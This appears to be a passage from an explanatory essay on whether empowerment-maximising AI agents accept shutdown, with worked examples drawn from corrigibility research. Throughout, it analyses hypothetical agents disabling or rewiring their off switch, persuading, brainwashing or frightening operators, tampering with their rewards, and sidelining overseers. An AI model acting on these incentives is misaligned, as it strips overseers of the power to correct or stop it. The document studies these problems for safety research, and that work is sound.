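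Their counterexample has two places, A and B. The agent always earns 0.9 per step in A. In B, it earns 1 per step unless someone interrupts it, in which case it earns 0 and returns to A. With a discount factor of 0.5 and at least a 50 per cent chance of interruption, an agent that takes interruptions into account gets 1.8 by staying in A and would get at most 1.75 by moving to B. A safely interruptible agent moves to B anyway, because B would be worth 2 without interruptions.

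*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment for this problem, in which the agent can step on a button that disables the interruption mechanism. An agent that took interruptions into account would get the highest reward by using the button, while a safely interruptible agent would ignore it.

In an empowerment maximiser, interruptions can affect the forward model as well as the values. Suppose a person stops a robot's wheels while it is trying to drive. If the robot records that it drove forward and didn't move, it learns that driving sometimes fails near people, which lowers its empowerment there. If it records that it braked, in line with Orseau and Armstrong's proposal, its model of driving doesn't change. Empowerment doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses each action, so a greedy agent that recorded interruptions this way would have no reason to avoid them.

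Q-learning alone wouldn't have the same effect on an agent that sums its empowerment. It would keep interruptions out of the update but not out of the rewards, because the agent calculates them with its forward model. If the model predicts that people stop robots, the agent gets a lower reward near people even when nobody stops it. On the open line, for example, predicting that a four-step pause is sure to happen would lower the reward from 4.39 bits to 3.70. The model would therefore also have to leave out the interruptions.

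The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which is impossible after permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of worlds, but that proof requires the agent to keep getting uninterrupted periods to explore. These results therefore apply to pauses. They show that a learner can ignore the risk of further pauses, but not that an agent which understands permanent shutdown would accept it.

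### Corrigibility and a no-go result

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They ask for more than obedience to a button. The agent shouldn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. For the narrower problem of shutdown, they list five criteria. An exact empowerment maximiser does poorly on most of them:

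| Criterion for the agent's objective | Pure empowerment maximiser |
|---|---|
| It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press | Fails: if the button only sends a request, the agent has no reason to obey |
| It gives no reason to prevent a press | Fails whenever the five premises hold |
| It gives no reason to cause a press | Passes, because no state scores below zero |
| It favours building other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | Fails: a helper that nobody else can turn off may give the agent more options |
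| It otherwise makes the agent pursue the programmers' goal | Fails unless empowerment is the goal |

An empowerment-seeking agent meets the criterion of having no incentive to cause its own shutdown if its values are exact. If a learned estimate puts the value of running below zero, the agent has a reason to get itself turned off. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might do harm to make its programmers press it. Thorstad leaves this criterion out of his version of the problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage its shutdown.

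Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the difficulty affects every agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward. Nayebi's no-go proposition covers a class of worlds with three special features:

- The agent has an "off" action that leads to an absorbing state with zero reward.
- It has a "rewire" action that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
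- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

According to the proposition, no single reward can satisfy all five criteria throughout this class. The proof covers each feature separately. The agent refuses to turn itself off whenever continuing is worth more than zero. It rewires its rewards because nothing else is worth as much. If the only route to a valuable resource passes through a catastrophe, it takes that route.

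The proposition applies to an agent that receives empowerment as its reward and sums it over time. It doesn't cover a greedy agent, because that agent compares only the next states, but a greedy agent also won't turn itself off while any other action has a positive score.

That part of the proof doesn't show that the agent would resist a human. The off action is one the agent takes itself, and the proof doesn't need a person who wants to press a button or an action that would stop them. An agent that refuses to turn itself off when nobody has asked it to can still be corrigible, since the criteria for corrigibility also require that it have no reason to cause its own shutdown. The result does show that an operator can't rely on an empowerment maximiser to carry out a shutdown command. Showing that it would also interfere with a button press requires the further premise that some action makes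 the press less likely.

Whether an empowerment maximiser would rewire itself depends on its design. A reinforcement learner that receives its empowerment as a number could gain by replacing that number with a larger one. An agent that scores predicted states with its current empowerment formula wouldn't gain this way, because a false number gives it no more control over what it will sense. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect the second agent to tamper with itself, though it may still become absorbed in a toy with many settings.

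The argument about catastrophes applies to both designs. An empowerment-seeking agent ignores harm to other people unless the harm changes what the agent can do. If the only way to a large hall is through a door that will crush someone, and the hall offers enough extra options, an agent that plans far enough ahead will go through the door. It would also have a reason to stop an operator from switching it off on the way.

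## Ways to make an empowerment-seeking agent accept being switched off

A designer who wants an empowerment-seeking agent to accept shutdown can change what it predicts people will do, change whose empowerment it maximises, or add rules separate from the empowerment measure. A good design would make the agent keep the switch working, stop when someone presses it, and leave the person free to decide whether to press it. An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others; for example, a robot that never tampers with its switch may still talk its operator out of using it.

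### Trusting the person who could stop it

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built the game companion that avoided its player's line of fire. They wanted a character that would help the player without knowing the player's goals. The companion looks two moves ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

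$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}\to\text{player}}$$

The last term is the capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. It keeps the companion close enough to help. For example, it can make the companion follow the player into a narrow corridor where the companion's own empowerment is low. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment.

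A trust function made the companion avoid its player less. Before the companion averages over what the player might do next, the function removes any player action that would probably cut the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero. Enemy attacks stay in the calculation.

The same function would partly work for an off switch. Suppose a robot has 4 bits of empowerment while it is running, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operator will press the switch on the next step. Without trust, the robot expects 3.6 bits if it leaves the switch alone and 4 bits if it disables the switch. With trust, it expects 4 bits either way, so it has no reason to disable the switch or avoid the operator. But it also has no reason to protect the switch, and would dismantle it for parts if that gained 0.01 bits. The function also covers only a total loss of empowerment, so the robot will still try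 to avoid a button that lets the operator slow it down and leave it with 1 bit.

A robot with this kind of trust predicts wrongly whenever the operator does use the switch. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that a companion could learn how players really behave, but a robot whose operator switched it off every evening would then learn not to trust the operator. The function also removes fatal mistakes from the robot's predictions, so a trusting robot would stand behind a reversing forklift because it predicts that the driver won't run it over.

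In one scene from *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, one enemy threatens the companion while another threatens the player, who has enough health to survive a hit. The companion saves itself and lets the player take the hit. It then kills the player's attacker before the player dies, and deals with its own attacker last. The paper's justification for letting the player take the hit is that the player may gain more from keeping a companion than from keeping a health point. When the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player. The evidence consists of example games, and the paper reports no survival rates.

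The sacrifice shows that concern for a person can outweigh a built-in aversion to death. But the player's life was in danger in that scene, whereas pressing an off switch usually changes the presser's options very little. Suppose the companion has 4 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of influence over the player. Shutdown would lower its weighted score by 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so it would favor being switched off only if that gave the player more than 2.2 extra bits of empowerment. The 0.3 weight also rewards the companion for being able to affect what the player perceives, which is a bad incentive for an agent that should leave the player's decisions alone.

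### Leaving the press out of the calculation

The trust function is a rough version of a more general remedy. An agent could compute its empowerment on the condition that nobody shuts it down:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S \mid r,\ \text{no shutdown})$$

If the probability of a press, $q$, doesn't depend on what the agent does, its ordinary empowerment is $(1-q)\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}$ by the erasure formula, where $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}$ is its empowerment conditional on no press. Disabling the switch changes $q$ but not $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}$, so an agent that maximizes $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}$ has no incentive to disable it. For example, the agent that could raise its 15-step score from 4.4 bits to 6 by disabling the switch has a conditional score of 6 bits either way. The agent also has to leave out the press when it averages over possible next states.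 Otherwise the chance of being off on the next step would still lower its score and give it a reason to disable the switch.

The incentive to disable the switch can return when the agent's actions affect whether the operator presses it. Suppose a robot faces four doors, and its operator will always switch it off if it goes through any of the first three. If the robot hasn't been switched off, it must have used the fourth door. Its conditional empowerment is therefore zero, and disabling the switch would raise it to 2 bits.

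Conditioning on no shutdown can also make the agent overlook faults in its equipment. The lamp that fails to follow its switch one time in ten gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment. If an operator always shuts the agent down after a failure, the lamp never fails in the cases without a shutdown, so the agent calculates its empowerment as a full bit despite the fault.

A better version computes empowerment in a model where the off switch is disconnected. The robot at the four doors then has 2 bits of empowerment whether or not the real switch works, and the faulty lamp gives 0.53 bits whatever the operator does. This is close to Orseau and Armstrong's proposal for interruptions, which also keeps the operator's intervention out of what the agent learns about the world. But the agent then ignores a useful warning, so it will walk through a forbidden door as readily as a permitted one, and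 the operator has to stop it every time.

Under either version, the agent is indifferent to the switch. It doesn't resist a press that cuts its power, but it has no reason to obey a shutdown request from a button, repair a broken switch or build helpers that anyone can turn off. Nayebi similarly objects that earlier indifference methods remove some incentives to avoid shutdown but don't ensure honesty or make an agent's successors accept shutdown.

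The same calculation would be dangerous if applied to accidents. Suppose a robot can choose between two paths. One is safe and leads to a place where it has 4 bits of empowerment. The other leads to a place where it has 5 bits, but carries a 50 per cent risk of a fatal fall. The paths ordinarily score 4 and 2.5, so the robot takes the safe one. If the scores are calculated on the condition that it survives, they are 4 and 5, and it takes the path that may kill it. A designer therefore has to remove the operator's presses of the off switch from the model but leave the falls in.

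That separation is hard to make if an accident triggers the switch. Many machines cut their own power when they tip over. If the robot's model treats this power cut as a shutdown and leaves it out, the robot will also ignore the risk of tipping over.

### Making the person's control the objective

A designer could give the agent a reason to value the switch instead of hiding it from the agent. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes that a robot maximise human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's later sensor readings. In the simulation of the robot that turns off near people, this empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the shutdown distance. A robot in the ring stops if the person steps towards it and keeps going if the person steps away, so the person's choice affects where the robot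 ends up.

The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same area, because the robot loses control over its position to the person. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource. They therefore prefer transfer empowerment from the human to the robot over the reverse, which the game companion used and which could reward a robot for taking control away from people.

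Transfer empowerment also rises if the robot responds reliably to what people do. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is highest where the robot has a clear view but is too far away to trigger the stop. A person could learn to steer such a robot with gestures.

The switch adds to this kind of control. Suppose a robot obeys four commands, each of which produces a different sensor reading. Its transfer empowerment over one step is 2 bits. An off switch adds a fifth reading, a blank one, and raises the score to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. A robot that seeks a high score will therefore repair a broken switch if its model includes the switch.

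After a permanent shutdown, however, transfer empowerment is zero, because nothing the person does will change the robot's readings again. The proof for a dead agent applies, with the person's actions in place of the robot's. After a temporary stop, transfer empowerment need not be zero, because the person can still choose whether to restart the robot.

| Situation | Transfer empowerment over one step (bits) |
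|---|---|
| Four commands and a working off switch | 2.32 |
| Four commands, switch disabled | 2.00 |
| Paused, and the person can restart it or not | 1.00 |
| Permanently off | 0 |

The robot therefore wants the person to be able to stop it, but doesn't want the person to do so. If the chance of a permanent press on the next step is $q$, a greedy robot's expected score is $2.32(1-q)$ bits with the switch and 2 bits without it. It keeps the switch if $q$ is below about 14 per cent and disables it otherwise. A robot that sums its scores with a discount factor of 0.99 disables the switch if the chance of a press is above about 0.16 per cent per step.

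The robot can avoid this trade-off by changing what the button does. Channel capacity depends on whether different actions have different results, not on which action has which result. If the robot rewires the off button so that pressing it makes the robot spin on the spot, the person still has five distinguishable commands and the score is still 2.32 bits, but the button no longer switches the robot off.

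Persuasion works just as well, because capacity doesn't depend on how likely the person is to choose each action. A robot that convinces its operator never to press the button keeps all 2.32 bits and no longer risks being switched off. Transfer empowerment is therefore a reasonable objective for a robot that people often pause and redirect, but a poor safeguard for one they may need to turn off permanently.

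### Making the person's options the objective

Human empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to that person's later sensor readings. A robot that maximises it scores a state by what the person can do there. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser that can't harm the robot bars the person's way. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands where it blocks the beam, and low when the robot stands right next to the person, because the robot is then in the way. The robot has an incentive to block the laser only when the person is close enough to get past, since the calculation covers only the next few steps.

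An off switch is one of the person's options, so this objective can also give the robot a reason to keep the switch working. But the switch adds to the person's empowerment only if their modelled sensors register whether the robot is on. In the simulations, the sensors register only the person's position, so an off switch that doesn't affect the person's movement would add nothing to their empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that the choice of sensors determines which of a person's abilities the robot will protect.

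How the robot rates an actual press of the switch depends on how useful the robot is to the person. Suppose the person can reach 16 different situations in one step with the robot's help, and only 4 without it. A working switch adds one more, in which the robot is off. The person then has 4.09 bits of empowerment with a working switch, 4 bits with a broken one, and 2 bits after the robot has shut down. A greedy robot would keep the switch working if the chance of a press on the next step were below about 4 per cent, and would otherwise disable it.

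A robot that gets in the person's way reaches the opposite conclusion. If the person can reach 8 situations while it is running and 16 once it is off, pressing the off switch raises the score from about 3 bits to 4, so the robot should welcome it. This is an advantage over the other empowerment objectives, but it depends on the robot knowing that it is doing harm. A robot that wrongly believes it is helping will resist shutdown, and people need an off switch most for that kind of mistake.

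Salge and Polani conjecture that self-preservation would return if a robot maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon, and that the robot would also respond to people, without separate terms for either, because a working robot can protect and help people later. They see this as a benefit because it could settle how much weight each aim should get. In their example, a robot might give one person a small scratch to prevent the destruction of all robots, because people would suffer far more injuries without them.

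By the same reasoning, the robot should prevent its own shutdown. A short horizon would weaken this motive but also stop the robot from protecting people against slower harms. Salge and Polani compare this with laws that restrict people's freedom today to prevent environmental damage later. A short-sighted robot would count such laws as a pure loss.

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that an AI that seeks to empower humans doesn't need a detailed model of their values to be safe. Nearly everyone's long-term goals are easier to achieve with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that gives people these things helps them pursue whatever they value. On this view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design, differing mainly in whose empowerment they calculate.

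Cannell discusses shutdown only briefly. He writes that corrigibility is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective, so an AI that maximises human empowerment wouldn't need it, though a mixed design might. But he also says that any practical system will have to approximate empowerment and learn to recognise the people it serves. An off switch is a safeguard against errors in both. Cannell also accepts that an altruistic AI would at first seek power for itself, as a selfish one would, and that an AI's words and actions alone might not reveal which kind it was. To tell them apart, he proposes examining the AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds.

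An experiment that Cannell cites in support also illustrates the risk. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant in a grid world to increase the choices available to another agent, the leader, without telling it the leader's goal. The assistant opened a door for the leader, and when it looked far enough ahead, it moved aside so that the leader could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When it looked less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. A robot that expects people to have fewer choices without it could block access to its off switch for the same reason.

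In a comment on Cannell's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised an objection about timing. An AI could help a person by gathering resources on Monday and handing them over on Tuesday. It could instead spend Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that the person gathers more resources from Tuesday on. That would be terrible, but the person may end up with just as much empowerment. Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would distinguish the two cases.

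The definition supports Byrnes. Capacity doesn't depend on what the person wants, so brainwashing them doesn't directly change the score, but it can change what they do and therefore their empowerment later. Suppose someone with 5 bits of empowerment plans to spend their savings on a holiday, which would leave them with 4 bits. If the AI changed their mind, they would invest the money and have 6. An AI that sums human empowerment over time prefers to change their mind. If the person wants to switch the AI off and would have fewer options without it, the AI prefers to change their mind about that too.

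Cannell replies that for an AI more capable than people, creating wealth for them directly would work better than brainwashing them. That may be true of wealth, but being more productive doesn't let an AI replace a person's decision about the off switch. Cannell himself expects that "using some clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment would be an easy early step. He also concedes that a purely long-term objective favours saving over spending, and suggests matching the AI's discount rate to people's or using learned human values for the short term.

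Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a correct concern for human welfare has no reason to destroy people but can still benefit from making them less likely to overrule it, which need not hurt anyone. In the extreme case, people keep a formal right to stop the agent but never exercise it.

Clark adds that the people who can switch an agent off are usually a tiny share of the people whose welfare counts. The argument applies equally to an agent that adds up human empowerment instead of welfare. Suppose the agent serves 1,000 people who each have 6 bits of empowerment, and five of them are overseers who can switch it off. Taking every option away from those five lowers total empowerment by 30 bits, but if staying on gives each of the other 995 an extra 0.1 bits, that adds 99.5 bits. Clark's result assumes that the agent counts everyone equally, that only the overseers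 are harmed, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected.

### An agent that isn't sure what it should want

Clark's last assumption fails for an agent that is uncertain about its objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied such an agent in the off-switch game, where a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it doesn't know exactly what they are, so the person's decision gives it useful information.

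Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 60 per cent confident that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it waits and the person always judges correctly, the bad plans never happen and waiting is worth 6. When the person makes mistakes, waiting is worth less:

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
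|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. It then has a reason to keep the switch working and not to interfere with the person's judgement, because it can learn nothing from a decision it has manipulated. These reasons weaken as the robot becomes more confident, and a robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring. Nayebi reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to defer, because deferring itself conveys information.

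Thorstad similarly argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would have bad results. An agent that cares about those results should want to stop. But an agent that maximises its own empowerment gets no such evidence from a request, because its objective is certain and doesn't include the operator's wishes. A robot that maximised human empowerment but wasn't sure whether it was helping could treat a press of the off switch as evidence that the person was better off without it, which would give it a reason to comply.

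### Putting shutdown ahead of everything else

Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores instead of relying on its doubts. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Empowerment could serve as the task score. The agent adds up the scores, weighted so that no gain in the task can make up for failing to defer.

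The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for the person and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. If $\alpha_1$ is the weight on deference, $\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on avoiding irreversible effects and $\alpha_5$ on the task, and $B$ is the largest size of the task score, one of the conditions is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Suppose the weights on the last three are 30, 20 and 1. The weight on deference must then be above 46 if the task score is a greedy agent's empowerment of at most 6 bits, and above 640 if the task score is a discounted sum that can reach 600. A designer who chose the weights for a short-sighted agent and then let it plan further ahead could lose the guarantee.

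Nayebi proves that in a single round of a version of the off-switch game, an agent following the best policy always waits for the human's decision, leaves the switch as usable as before and sends only true messages. Another theorem, which covers longer tasks and agents that create other agents, bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, so small errors need not remove the protection.

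Salge and Polani considered ranking their three kinds of empowerment in strict order of priority, but saw a problem. Human empowerment, which comes first, nearly always differs at least slightly between actions, so the robot would almost never use the second kind to choose. Nayebi's deference score takes only a few values, so many actions tie and the lower-priority scores can decide between them.

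The design does well at making the agent preserve the switch and accept being switched off, but less well at preventing it from influencing the person's decision. An assistant gets the maximum score for truthfulness if everything it says is true, so it could still mention only the facts that favour leaving it on. The design also depends on the person paying attention. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and proves a benefit only if the person switches the agent off whenever acting would be worse than stopping.

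### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley, who modelled the agent with a shutdown button, also proposes a way to remove its motive to resist shutdown. His agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It would rather collect three coins than two in a life of ten steps, but has no preference between a life of ten steps and one of twenty. It therefore has no reason to prolong its life in order to collect more coins.

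Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained reinforcement learners along these lines. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could lengthen an episode by stepping on a button. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible given the episode's length, and for making each length equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse than ordinary ones. Suppose a short episode offers one coin and a long one offers ten. An ordinary agent lengthens the episode and collects ten. A neutral agent does so half the time and averages 5.5 coins, and the loss grows without limit as the long episode offers more. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each episode only with others of the same length. They acknowledge the difference.

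A neutral agent might also still disable the switch. If doing so made its life longer, an agent trained to make short and long lives equally likely would disable the switch half the time. It would need a separate reason not to tamper, and Thornley himself argues that training a direct aversion to tampering would be difficult.

Comparing only lives of the same length isn't enough to stop an empowerment maximiser from disabling its switch, because the risk of being switched off also lowers its empowerment at each step. The agent in the earlier example has 4.4 bits of empowerment per step with the switch and 6 without it, so in a life of exactly 50 steps it would still collect more by disabling the switch first. The designer would also have to compute each step's empowerment as if the switch were disconnected. Lives of the same length would then score the same with or without the switch.

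### Making the agent want to be switched off

A designer could also go beyond indifference and reward the agent for shutting down. An agent that gets 6 bits of empowerment per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, expects a discounted total of 600 bits from running forever, so it would choose to shut down for any reward above 600. If a fault or an attacker gave such an agent control of its own switch, it would turn itself off, which is much safer than refusing to stop.

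To get any work out of the agent, the operator has to keep the switch out of its reach and press it only when the job is done. Suppose the job takes 50 steps and shutdown is worth 1,000. At the start, a shutdown at the end of the job is worth about 605 after discounting, and the empowerment the agent collects on the way adds about 237, for a total of 842. If the agent could frighten the operator into pressing the switch at once, it would get the full 1,000. The agent would therefore accept being switched off and keep the switch working, but it would have a strong incentive to influence the operator.
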